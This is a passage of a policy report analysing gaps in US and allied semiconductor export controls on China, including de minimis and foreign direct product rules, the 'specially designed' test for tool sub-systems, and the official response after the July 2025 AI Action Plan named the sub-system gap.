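# Loopholes in US and allied semiconductor export controls, and what follows when officials acknowledge them

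## How chip export controls work and where gaps come from

Semiconductor export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain chips or chipmaking machines to particular countries or buyers, or for particular uses. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan apply such controls to China, and the US rules are the broadest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS published the first large set in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), citing China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses.

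US officials have said several times that the controls leave gaps. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, for instance, the White House wrote that the United States and its allies control the major systems for making chips but leave many of their component sub-systems uncontrolled. These gaps arise because of how the rules apply to goods and buyers, and because many of the same machines can make both old and new kinds of chip.

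### Chips and the machines that make them

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a polished disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. A deposition tool lays down a thin film, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto this coating, a developer washes part of the coating away, and an etching tool cuts into the film where it is uncovered. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Cleaning tools remove residue, and metrology and inspection tools measure the result and look for defects. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times before another plant cuts it into chips, packages them and tests them.

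The industry labels each chip generation by a "node" in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. US rules treat logic chips (processors) at 16/14 nanometres or below as advanced, and factories in China that make them face the strictest controls.

Lithography largely determines how fine a pattern a fab can print. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy them. It can buy immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have water between the lens and the wafer. A fab can use these to make finer patterns than a single exposure allows by exposing and etching the same layer several times, which is called multipatterning. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, depends on this method for its 7-nanometre chips, including AI chips for Huawei, according to *Understanding the Biden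 Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Many of the etching, deposition and cleaning tools that work on a 28-nanometre line may also work on a 7-nanometre one.

Five companies sell most of these tools. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines and is the only producer of EUV machines. Three of the companies are American. Applied Materials and Lam Research sell deposition and etching tools, Applied Materials also makes ion implanters, and KLA specialises in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, sells coating, etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) estimated that the five companies together hold 80–85% of the world market. McGuire is a former White House and State Department official, and he was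 arguing for much tighter controls. He also estimated that tools account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and that Chinese toolmakers held only 14% of their home market in 2023. The controls have force because China depends on foreign suppliers for these tools.

### Four ways to attach a control

A US export control is usually a licence requirement plus a policy on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications. Applications to supply an advanced fab in China usually face a "presumption of denial", so the requirement works much like a ban. BIS can attach a licence requirement to an item, a buyer, an end use or an American's activities.

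BIS keeps a Commerce Control List and gives every entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For some entries, an exporter needs a licence to ship to any buyer in China. One of these country-wide controls covers ECCN 3B001, which includes many of the deposition, etching and lithography tools that matter most for advanced chips. The exporter has to know only what the item is and where it is going. McGuire prefers this kind of control because it leaves few openings for diversion inside China.

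A product that falls just outside a control's technical description can be exported to almost anyone, which leaves a gap. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia reduced the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the altered versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) counts this among the workarounds that targeted controls made possible. BIS changed the thresholds in 2023, restricting both chips.

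Some controls depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. Under BIS regulations, the requirement applies whenever a listed organisation is a party to the transaction, for the items specified in its entry.

A list of named companies misses any company that has not been added to it. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, and the new company resumed technology licensing and partnerships with US and foreign firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS has never presented the list as complete. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it told exporters that they would still have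 to check unlisted buyers themselves.

Some controls depend on the end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the goods. The main rule for chipmaking is BIS's *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. An exporter needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knows it will be used to make chips at an advanced fab in China. If the exporter knows that the fab makes chips but cannot tell whether they are advanced, the exporter still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list. The section also covers listed items that will help a Chinese company build its own chipmaking tools.

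This kind of control covers the widest range of goods, but it depends on facts that the buyer knows best. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes having reason to know, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by ignoring the evidence. But an exporter who makes proper checks and gets a false answer may have broken no rule. BIS also treats each building as a separate facility, so a company can make advanced chips in one building and buy tools more freely for the one next to it. In December 2024 BIS added a warning sign, or "red flag", for buildings with a physical connection that lets production run across them.

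An end-use control must also define the forbidden use, and products can fall just outside that definition, as they can with an item description. Until December 2024 BIS classed DRAM, the main working memory of computers, as advanced if its half-pitch was 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS explained that fabs could fit in far more memory while keeping the half-pitch above 18 nanometres, either by using more compact cells or by stacking layers. It replaced the half-pitch test, and DRAM now counts as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or its density is above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

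BIS can also regulate what US persons do, even when the goods involved are outside the EAR. *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a US person to get a licence to ship foreign goods to an advanced Chinese fab for use in making chips, or to service them there. It exempts individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or a listed allied country, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in it. An American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker can therefore do maintenance work there without a licence, but would need one if the employer were Chinese. An American toolmaker still needs a licence, because the exemption covers only individuals and the company is itself a US person.

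BIS combines these methods. For tools useful mainly for advanced chips, it restricts exports to all of China. For the larger group of tools used to make both older and advanced chips, it restricts exports only by buyer and end use. CSIS traces this design to the original October 2022 rules. The design protects much trade, but it also places the most versatile machines under the controls that depend most on identifying buyers and knowing how they will use the machines.

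### Reaching goods made outside the United States

Controls on items, buyers and end uses apply only to goods that are "subject to the EAR". American-made goods have that status wherever they are. Foreign-made goods acquire it mainly through the de minimis rule, which is based on their American content, or through a foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which is based on the American technology used to make them.

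BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* sets the ordinary threshold for China at 25%. A foreign product falls under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than that share of its value. Suppose that a foreign company sells a tool for $10 million and that the tool contains $2 million of controlled US parts:

$2 million ÷ $10 million = 20%

The de minimis rule gives BIS no authority over the sale to China of a foreign-made tool whose controlled US content is below a 25% threshold. With a 0% threshold, any controlled US content brings the tool under the rule. Even then, the seller needs a licence only if a control applies to that tool, destination, buyer or use.

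The 25% threshold gives toolmakers a reason to replace American parts. If the tool in the example contained $2.6 million of controlled parts, they would make up 26% of its value and BIS would have jurisdiction. Replacing $100,000 of those parts with Japanese ones would lower the share to exactly 25%, which the rule still treats as de minimis. Companies that commented on the 2022 controls warned BIS of this effect, which they called "designing out" American products.

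The counting method creates a second gap. BIS tells companies to count only US parts that would need a licence for the destination country, and to ignore licence requirements that arise from the Entity List or from an end use. A US vacuum pump that needs no licence for China adds nothing to the total, even if the final buyer is a listed fab that could not lawfully buy the pump on its own without a licence. The $10 million tool could contain $6 million of US parts and still be counted at 20%, provided only $2 million of those parts needed a licence for China.

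BIS has removed the threshold for some tools. In October 2023 it set a 0% threshold for one class of lithography machine intended for making advanced logic chips, unless the country that first exported the machine had put it on its own control list. Japan had added immersion lithography to its list that July. In December 2024 BIS extended the 0% threshold to many more tools that contain a US-origin chip, again with exceptions for certain allied countries.

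An FDPR can cover a product with no American parts. In the general form set out in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. In 2020 BIS used this reasoning to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, from making chips that Huawei had designed, because TSMC made them on American equipment.

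Each of the several FDPRs applies to a particular combination of products, destinations and buyers. A foreign product can fall outside a rule because of its type or because the rule does not cover the company receiving it. BIS advises that when a part is subject to an Entity List FDPR, the larger foreign product containing it is not necessarily subject to the EAR, and the seller must test the larger product separately. However, the two FDPRs that BIS added in December 2024 for chipmaking tools can apply to a tool because it contains a single chip made with American equipment.

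### How the rules built up

The United States first targeted individual companies. It put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018 and SMIC in 2020, and in 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to block exports of EUV machines to China. The much broader rules of October 2022 created new ECCNs for advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking tools, along with end-use controls, limits on the activities of US persons, and FDPRs for advanced computing and supercomputers. In October 2023 BIS revised the chip thresholds, added more types of tool and wrote a common definition of an advanced chip. In December 2024 it added the two FDPRs for tools, controls on high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that AI chips need), the new DRAM definition and 140 entries to the Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*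 (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers data centres that rent out computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS wrote in 2024 that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls". Each revision since 2022 has added exceptions as well as restrictions, and companies study both.

The Netherlands and Japan keep their own control lists under their own laws. The US government negotiated with both to bring the three countries' lists closer together, but it cannot change the Dutch or Japanese lists itself. McGuire says the allies' country-wide controls on tools largely match the American ones, but their other controls do not. As of November 2025, both allies still let their companies sell less advanced tools to advanced Chinese fabs and most components to Chinese toolmakers, and they placed few limits on servicing.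 A Dutch or Japanese company may therefore be free to fill an order that an American competitor must refuse.

### Loopholes, violations and deliberate limits

A loophole is a lawful transaction that defeats the stated aim of a control. Smuggling also defeats the aim, but it breaks the rule, and the remedy is better enforcement rather than a new rule. People in the industry described evasion of this kind to CSIS, saying that SMIC, Huawei and other Chinese companies had obtained US equipment through networks of shell companies that deceived the exporters. A sale to an unlisted affiliate that is open about who it is and what it makes may instead be a loophole.

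Companies and regulators sometimes disagree about whether a sale is legal. Applied Materials argued that ion implanters it had done substantial work on abroad were foreign products, which would have let it use the de minimis rule. BIS rejected the argument and imposed a record penalty. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS made clear that assembly in another country does not turn American goods into foreign ones.

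Officials left other gaps on purpose. BIS wrote in 2023 that it had taken a "scalpel approach", meaning the narrowest restrictions that would serve national security without unduly disturbing trade. It left ordinary tools for older-chip fabs largely unrestricted. It also confirmed that the control on helping China to build tools does not cover replacement parts for a finished machine already in use in a fab, although the separate control on advanced fabs may. The exemption for Americans at allied companies was also deliberate. Much revenue depends on these choices. McGuire reports that in 2024 the three large US toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China.

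Whether a deliberate limit in the controls is also a loophole depends on what the controls are meant to achieve. BIS's stated aim is to impede the production of advanced chips, and a tool that stays on a 28-nanometre line does not defeat that aim. McGuire also wants to stop China from dominating the market for older chips, and proposes a country-wide control on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, which fabs use to make all advanced chips and many older ones. Under that broader aim, selling a tool to the 28-nanometre line is a policy failure, but it is not a loophole in the existing rules, because officials never wrote them to prevent it. Cases are harder to classify when officials left a tool uncontrolled for older production and fabs then used it to make advanced chips.

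An official acknowledgement is a statement by a government, an agency or a legislature that a particular gap exists. Five facts help to establish whether it changed policy:

- who made the statement, and whether they had the power to close the gap
- when they made it
- whether a binding measure followed, such as a regulation, a statute or a formal licence requirement, as opposed to guidance or a recommendation
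- how much of the gap the measure covered, once one subtracts exempt countries, companies and products
- whether the measure stayed in force

The date of a statement matters because BIS often describes a gap in the same document that closes it, as it did with DRAM. Such a statement explains a decision the agency had already made, so it is weak evidence that acknowledgement led to the decision. A statement that comes months or years before any measure is more informative, especially if it comes from a body that cannot write the rule itself, though the measure may still have had other causes.

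Export controls have become part of trade negotiations, and BIS can suspend a rule as quickly as it can issue one. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. That November, after the rule had been in force for about six weeks, BIS suspended it for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

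## Controls on complete tools that leave sub-systems free

Toolmakers buy many of the complex modules, or sub-systems, in their chipmaking tools from specialist suppliers, most of which sell to more than one toolmaker. Before the US rules of October 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) named access to foreign components as one of five things that could help Chinese toolmakers catch up, along with subsidies, copied designs, engineers with experience abroad and close work with fabs. CSET recommended that the United States and its allies control the components as well as the machines.

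US and allied governments came to control complete chipmaking tools far more tightly than their sub-systems. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American etching tool may still be able to buy many of the sub-systems it needs to build its own.

### Inside an etching tool

A plasma etching tool etches wafers in a sealed metal chamber. A robot arm passes each wafer through a valve and sets it on a chuck, a plate that holds the wafer flat by electric charge and controls its temperature. Vacuum pumps lower the pressure to about a ten-thousandth of an atmosphere or less. A gas-delivery unit then lets in small, measured amounts of gas, usually containing fluorine or chlorine.

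A power generator sends radio-frequency (RF) current into the chamber, commonly at 13.56 million cycles a second. The current knocks electrons off the gas molecules and turns the gas into a plasma, and reactive fragments from the plasma eat into the exposed film. Many tools have another generator connected to the chuck, which pulls charged particles straight down onto the wafer so that the tool cuts downwards rather than sideways. The pumps carry away the waste gas, and a valve in front of them keeps the pressure steady.

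Small errors in any of these modules spoil the result. McGuire told the House subcommittee that an advanced etching tool has to stop at exactly the right atomic layer across billions of features. It cannot do that if the generator's power drifts or the gas unit lets in slightly too much gas.

| Sub-system | What it does | Examples of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Power generator | Supplies the current that makes the plasma | MKS and Advanced Energy (US), Daihen (Japan), Trumpf (Germany) |
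| Vacuum pump | Empties the chamber and removes waste gas | Ebara (Japan), Edwards (UK), Pfeiffer (Germany) |
| Valves | Seal the chamber and regulate pressure and gas flow | VAT (Switzerland), Fujikin (Japan), Swagelok (US) |
| Gas delivery | Measures and mixes the gases | Horiba (Japan), Ichor and Ultra Clean (US) |
| Wafer chuck | Holds the wafer and controls its temperature | Shinko Electric and TOTO (Japan) |

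Many deposition tools contain the same kinds of module, because they too need a vacuum, a gas supply, something to hold the wafer and often a plasma. Tools for older chips also share many modules with tools for newer ones. Factories outside the chip industry also use RF generators and vacuum pumps, for example to make solar cells and display screens or to coat glass.

Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of sub-systems, according to McGuire. He adds that toolmakers often design their machines to accept modules from several vendors, so if they lose one supplier they can often switch to another.

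### How far Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign parts

Naura, based in Beijing, sells deposition, etching and cleaning tools. AMEC, based in Shanghai, is best known for etching tools. CSET used revenue data from the research firm TechInsights to calculate that each company had about 5% of the world market for dry etching tools in 2024, up four to five percentage points since 2019. Over the same period, Naura's share of the market for physical vapour deposition tools, one of the main ways of coating a wafer with metal, rose from 1% to 10%. Chinese companies still had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most demanding kind of deposition.

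China's chipmaking-tool industry as a whole remains small but has grown quickly. McGuire put its share of the world market at 3.2% in 2023. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December 2024 rules by the research firm Rhodium Group, found that the combined sales of China's five largest publicly traded makers of wafer-processing tools had grown at an annualised rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters.

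These figures count finished tools. A Naura etching tool with a Japanese generator and a British pump counts as a Chinese sale at its full price, so market share does not measure how much of the machine is Chinese. McGuire's best figure on dependence is also indirect. He estimates that a fab equipped only with Chinese tools could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nanometres, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. He expects China to remain extremely reliant on US and allied components to build its own tools, but gives no percentage.

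Rhodium Group thought that losing US parts suppliers was unlikely to slow Chinese toolmakers much, because they had spent years reducing their reliance on those suppliers and stockpiling components.

The two views are compatible if Japanese and European parts are good substitutes for American ones. A Chinese toolmaker that lost only its American suppliers could then switch to the others with little harm, but losing all foreign suppliers would hurt it badly. The United States has tried cutting off only the American suppliers.

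### The "specially designed" test

The US control on advanced tools, ECCN 3B001, also covers components "specially designed" for them. Since October 2013, BIS has applied a long legal definition of this phrase wherever it appears on the agency's control list. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describes the definition's structure as "catch-and-release". Paragraph (a) catches an item, and paragraph (b) may then release it.

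BIS worded paragraph (a) broadly. It covers an item if its developers gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance described in a control. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a machine on the list. The paragraph therefore catches an ordinary vacuum pump that goes into a controlled etching tool, even if the pump has nothing to do with what makes the tool advanced.

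Paragraph (b) has six releases, and a part needs to meet only one of them:

- The government has already classified the part under an entry that does not use the phrase "specially designed", or as an item with no entry at all.
- The part is a screw, washer, spring, wire or other minor piece named in the definition.
- The same part goes into another product that is, or once was, in production, and that product is off the control list or on it only for anti-terrorism reasons.
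- The developer knew that the part would go into both controlled products and products of that lightly regulated kind.
- The developer made a general-purpose part, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
- The developer intended the part only for products outside the control list, or for a mix of those and products under anti-terrorism controls.

Anti-terrorism controls are the lightest on the list, and on their own they do not require a licence for China. Many tools for making older chips fall under them. BIS controls two entries for less advanced chipmaking equipment, 3B991 and 3B992, only for anti-terrorism reasons.

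The gap comes mainly from the release for parts already in production. Suppose a toolmaker uses the same model of generator in an advanced etching tool covered by 3B001 and an older one covered by 3B991. Paragraph (a) catches the generator because it is used in the advanced tool, but paragraph (b) releases it because it is also used in the older one. The supplier can then ship the generator to China without a licence under 3B001, even though it works in the advanced tool that China cannot buy.

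This release applies regardless of the supplier's original purpose. BIS confirms in its FAQs that a component developed for a strictly controlled product stops being "specially designed" once a lightly controlled product in production uses it. A toolmaker that designs a generator for its best machine and later reuses it in a cheaper one can therefore free the generator from control, perhaps unintentionally. The three releases that depend on the developer's intent are harder to use, because BIS requires documents from the time of development to prove it.

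A modified part can also qualify, but only if the supplier changed its shape solely to make it fit. In BIS's example, a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft keeps its release if the maker alters it only to fit a military aircraft, but not if the maker also changes the fuel flow. By the same reasoning, a generator with a new mounting bracket would keep its release, while one that delivered higher power would lose it until a lightly controlled product in production also used the new version. The rule therefore releases parts that toolmakers reuse from machine to machine, while custom parts stay controlled.

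A part that is not controlled under 3B001 may still be controlled under 3B991, a less strict entry that covers parts specially designed for older tools. BIS gives the example of a gasket used in a type of tractor that is under anti-terrorism controls. The gasket counts as a specially designed tractor part if it is used only in those tractors, but not if it is also used in ordinary pick-up trucks. Similarly, a generator used only in chipmaking tools could fall outside 3B001 but remain under 3B991. If a manufacturer also used it in a glass-coating machine that is not on the control list, the generator could fall outside both entries. It would then be "EAR99", the label for goods that are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the list.

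Some parts have their own entry, so the test does not apply to them. ECCN 2A226, for instance, covers valves that are at least 5 millimetres in nominal size, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or some of their alloys. An exporter can tell whether the entry covers a valve by examining it, without knowing which machines use it.

The test is also limited because a component can be specially designed for an advanced tool only if someone uses it in one, and much of what Chinese toolmakers build falls below the thresholds for advanced tools. Rhodium Group expected the December 2024 controls on components for advanced tools to have little direct effect on these companies in the near term, because even the strongest of them were well behind the leading edge.

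### Controls on parts by end use and by buyer

BIS has two other ways to stop a part that the "specially designed" test releases. One is § 744.23, which controls listed items that will help a Chinese company build chipmaking tools or their components. It includes items under anti-terrorism controls, so a generator classified under 3B991 instead of 3B001 still needs a licence when it goes to a Chinese toolmaker. An EAR99 generator does not, because it is not on the list.

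American and allied toolmakers also have parts made in China, and the end-use control could have cut off the workshops that supply them. BIS issued a temporary general licence for this trade, which companies could use without applying. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* sets out the terms as of February 2025. A company could send certain less restricted parts and equipment to a workshop in China if the workshop was making components at the direction of a firm headquartered in the United States or a specified partner country. Firms with a Chinese majority owner did not qualify. Companies could not use the licence to help a Chinese toolmaker build its own machines or to get round the Entity List.

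The current status of this licence is unclear. The February 2025 text gives its expiry date as 31 December 2026. However, BIS made several October 2023 amendments to the same paragraph effective only until 1 January 2026, and eCFR's *Updates for January 1, 2026* (2026) records two amendments to Part 736 expiring on that day. In the version of the supplement that BIS had online in April 2026, the word "Reserved" stood in place of the whole paragraph. The expiry of the amendments probably explains this, and BIS may not have intended to end the licence a year early. Under the April text, though, a toolmaker with a Chinese workshop had no general licence and would have had to apply for an individual one.

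BIS can also restrict the buyer. Most of the 140 companies it added to the Entity List in December 2024 were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, according to CSIS. Rhodium Group said the additions included nearly every major Chinese supplier of chipmaking tools, components and materials, and considered Naura the most important. It noted one prominent exception, AMEC, which BIS removed from a list of pre-approved buyers at the company's request but did not add to the Entity List.

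A listing is stronger than the end-use control because it covers EAR99 parts and does not depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. BIS also applies a presumption of denial to most applications to supply these companies. But a listing applies only to the company named, and BIS has suspended the rule that would extend it to majority-owned affiliates.

CSIS asked why the new listings were necessary, since the end-use controls should already have covered most of what worried BIS about these companies. It answered partly that a listing removes doubt about sales that BIS had previously licensed. It also noted that the allies had no comparable controls on selling components to Chinese toolmakers, and it expected the list to help Dutch and Japanese officials, who have fewer staff to assess each buyer. But most sales of components need no licence under Dutch and Japanese rules, so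 the list cannot guide licensing officers on those sales.

### The Dutch and Japanese position

Like the United States, the Netherlands and Japan control components specially designed for tools whose export they restrict to all of China. Beyond those controls, McGuire says, neither country restricts component exports to China or sales to Chinese toolmakers. They have no equivalent of the American end-use control on toolmaking or of the December 2024 listings.

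US listings do not fill the gap, because they apply only to goods subject to the EAR, and a generator that a Japanese company designs and builds in Japan usually is not. The United States could control such a generator through one of the two FDPRs for chipmaking tools that BIS added in December 2024. One covers specified advanced tools going anywhere in China, while the other covers a much wider range of equipment and components, but only for companies with a "Footnote 5" designation on the Entity List.

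BIS gave that mark to sixteen organisations, which Rhodium Group describes as fabs and research centres working closely with Huawei, including several SMIC subsidiaries. It did not give it to Chinese toolmakers generally. Both rules also exempt goods from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. Germany received its exemption although, according to Rhodium, it had until then resisted aligning its controls with US controls. German companies supply lasers and precision optics for advanced lithography machines.

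McGuire proposes giving every Chinese toolmaker the Footnote 5 mark and suspending the exemptions until allies match the US controls. Both changes are necessary. If BIS marked Naura but kept the exemption for Japan, a Japanese supplier could keep selling to it. If BIS ended the exemption without marking Naura, the wider rule would still not apply to Naura's purchases.

The threat of a future rule can discourage sales that are still legal. Rhodium Group thought in December 2024 that some foreign suppliers might avoid listed Chinese toolmakers for fear that BIS would later add the Footnote 5 designation to those toolmakers' listings. In November 2025, however, McGuire testified that Chinese toolmakers had continued to buy sub-systems from allied companies, "significantly blunting" the effect of the US controls. He gave no figure for these legal purchases, so the size of the trade is uncertain.

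### One power generator, four sales

Suppose an American company and a Japanese company make RF generators with the same performance, each in its own country. Toolmakers use both generators in advanced etching tools and in older ones still in production, but nobody uses them outside the chip industry. The production release therefore takes the American generator out of 3B001 and leaves it in 3B991.

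Two Chinese toolmakers want to buy the generator, and both say openly that they will put it into etching tools they are building for chip factories. One, like Naura, is on the Entity List without a Footnote 5 designation. The other is not on the list and has no listed owner.

| Seller | Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | Listed toolmaker | Yes, and BIS will probably refuse | The Entity List requirement covers the generator whatever its classification |
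| US company | Unlisted toolmaker | Yes | The generator is on the control list, and the seller knows that a Chinese company will use it to build chipmaking tools |
| Japanese company | Listed toolmaker | No | The generator is not subject to the EAR, and Japan does not restrict the sale |
| Japanese company | Unlisted toolmaker | No | The same reasons apply |

American content does not change the Japanese result. Say that the generator sells for $50,000 and contains $4,000 of American transistors, which need no licence for China and so do not count under the de minimis rule. The controlled share is:

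$0 ÷ $50,000 = 0%

The share is the same for both buyers. The Japanese generator probably also contains chips made with American equipment, the kind of link that the December 2024 FDPRs use. But the generator is not one of the advanced tools that the first rule covers, neither buyer has a Footnote 5 designation, and Japan is exempt from both rules.

Under US rules, the generator can become EAR99 if a manufacturer also puts the American model into a glass-coating machine that is not on the control list. The US company could then sell it to the unlisted toolmaker without a licence, since the end-use control on toolmaking covers only items on the control list. It would still need a licence to sell to the listed toolmaker.

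If the two companies had instead developed their generators for one advanced etching tool and sold them for nothing else, the generators would be specially designed for a tool that both governments control. The American company would need a US licence to sell to any buyer in China, and the Japanese company would need a licence from Tokyo. The two systems differ over common parts, but not over custom parts like these.

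In the original case, the listed toolmaker buys the Japanese generator. It may have to retune its machine, but it can keep building etching tools. The American company loses the sale to a competitor, so US component makers, as well as security officials, have a reason to want matching allied rules. McGuire presents his proposal partly as a way to let American suppliers compete on equal terms.

### Why the White House and McGuire describe the controls differently

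Four months after the AI Action Plan described many sub-systems as uncontrolled, McGuire listed several US controls on components, including one that blocks exports to most major Chinese toolmakers. An American company could not freely sell generators to Naura, for example, although the plan read alone might suggest that it could.

The two accounts are consistent if controls on items are separated from controls on buyers and uses. Most sub-systems are free of item controls. Few have their own entry, and the "specially designed" test releases many that toolmakers use in both older and newer machines. McGuire's list consists largely of controls on buyers, which stop the same goods from reaching particular companies. The White House was also describing the United States and its allies together, and the allies have almost none of these buyer controls. McGuire agrees on that point, calling the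 freedom of Japanese and other allied vendors "a significant loophole".

The word "loophole" fits here because BIS's stated aim included components. In its December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS described controls on chipmaking equipment "and related parts and components" as central to countering China's plans for making advanced chips. A lawful sale of a Japanese generator to a listed Chinese toolmaker works against that aim. The word fits less well when the generator ends up in a tool for older chips, which BIS chose to restrict less tightly. The supplier often cannot tell which chips the tool will make, because the same etching tool may work on production lines for both.

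The remaining gap in the American controls is fairly narrow, consisting mainly of EAR99 parts going to toolmakers that BIS has not listed and purchases through unlisted affiliates. BIS could close much of it by writing entries for particular sub-systems or adding names to the Entity List. The gap in the allied controls is much wider, since it includes most components and every Chinese toolmaker. To close it, the United States would have to either persuade the allied governments to change their own rules or withdraw the exemptions it gives them from the American rules.

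## The sub-system gap after the White House named it in July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House told the Commerce Department to develop export controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking tools. By early December 2026, BIS had issued no known rule controlling those sub-systems. In that time the United States and China agreed to a trade truce, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the gap, and BIS wrote new China rules on other subjects.

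### What the plan asked for

In *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), under the heading "Plug Loopholes in Existing Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls", the White House wrote that the United States and its closest allies dominate the supply of many essential chipmaking parts and techniques but leave many sub-systems uncontrolled. It asked Commerce to lead the work on new controls but did not say which sub-systems to control, for which buyers, or by when.

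In a separate passage on allies, the administration said it wanted partner countries to follow US controls and not "backfill", which means selling China what American companies no longer may, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement*. If they did backfill, the United States should use the FDPR or "secondary tariffs", which would penalise a country for its trade with China. WorldECR's *AI ‘Action Plan’ paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025) highlighted a related proposal for a strategic plan to "induce" allies to adopt complementary controls. A sub-system control would depend heavily on this part of the plan because Japanese and European companies make many of the same modules as American companies.

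The plan changed no company's legal obligations, so an American company that could sell a vacuum pump to China without a licence before it was published on 23 July could still do so afterwards. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), called it a "policy roadmap" and distinguished it from three executive orders that President Trump signed alongside it. Those orders dealt with "woke" AI in the federal government, permits for data centres and the promotion of American AI exports, not with chipmaking equipment.

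To make the recommendation binding, BIS has to amend the EAR. BIS drafts a rule, the White House budget office's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it, and BIS publishes it in the Federal Register. BIS can move quickly by issuing an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented. It can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular sales. The White House directs BIS, so it could have closed the American side of the gap without waiting for Congress or any ally.

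### Trade talks and a reported freeze

On 28 July 2025, five days after the plan came out, the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS in recent months to avoid tough moves on China. The newspaper cited current and former officials. According to the Reuters summary in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal*, the aim was to protect trade talks with Beijing and help Trump get a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House and Commerce did not respond to its request for comment, made outside business hours.

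If the report was right, the White House published a call for new controls while BIS was under instructions to hold back. Other evidence from the same month shows export controls entering the trade talks. Nvidia said it would resume sales to China of its H20 chip, which the administration had restricted in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resumption was part of negotiations over rare earths and magnets, whose supply China dominates.

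BIS still took some action against Chinese companies after July 2025. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), counted 32 additions to the Entity List in September and 29 in October. BIS also issued its rule on majority-owned affiliates in September. The sharper change came after the trade truce at the end of October. BIS suspended the affiliates rule, and in the first half of 2026 it added nobody to the Entity List.

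BIS's list of planned rules, published in September 2025, gave no sign of work on sub-systems. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) described more than twenty new rulemakings. The closest was a licence requirement, worked out with international partners, for certain deposition equipment used to fill gaps with tungsten or lay down ruthenium, but it would control machines rather than their sub-systems. The list was the agency's spring agenda and gave July and August 2025 as target dates for some rules, so BIS had probably drafted much of it before the White House published its plan. The omission of sub-systems is therefore weak evidence of how the administration responded to the plan.

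### The hearing of November 2025

On 20 November 2025 a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing titled "Export Control Loopholes: Chipmaking Tools and their Subcomponents". McGuire gave the testimony used in the previous sections at this hearing. Dean Ball also testified. He had helped draft the AI Action Plan in the White House science office and had since joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

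Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told the subcommittee that specialised components often escape control, which lets Chinese companies rebuild advanced tools themselves. He added that American and allied companies may sell China even some parts of EUV lithography machines, but did not say which. The claim is surprising, since China cannot buy an EUV machine and the controls on these machines also cover specially designed parts. Ball presumably meant parts that other machines also use, or general-purpose parts not designed for EUV.

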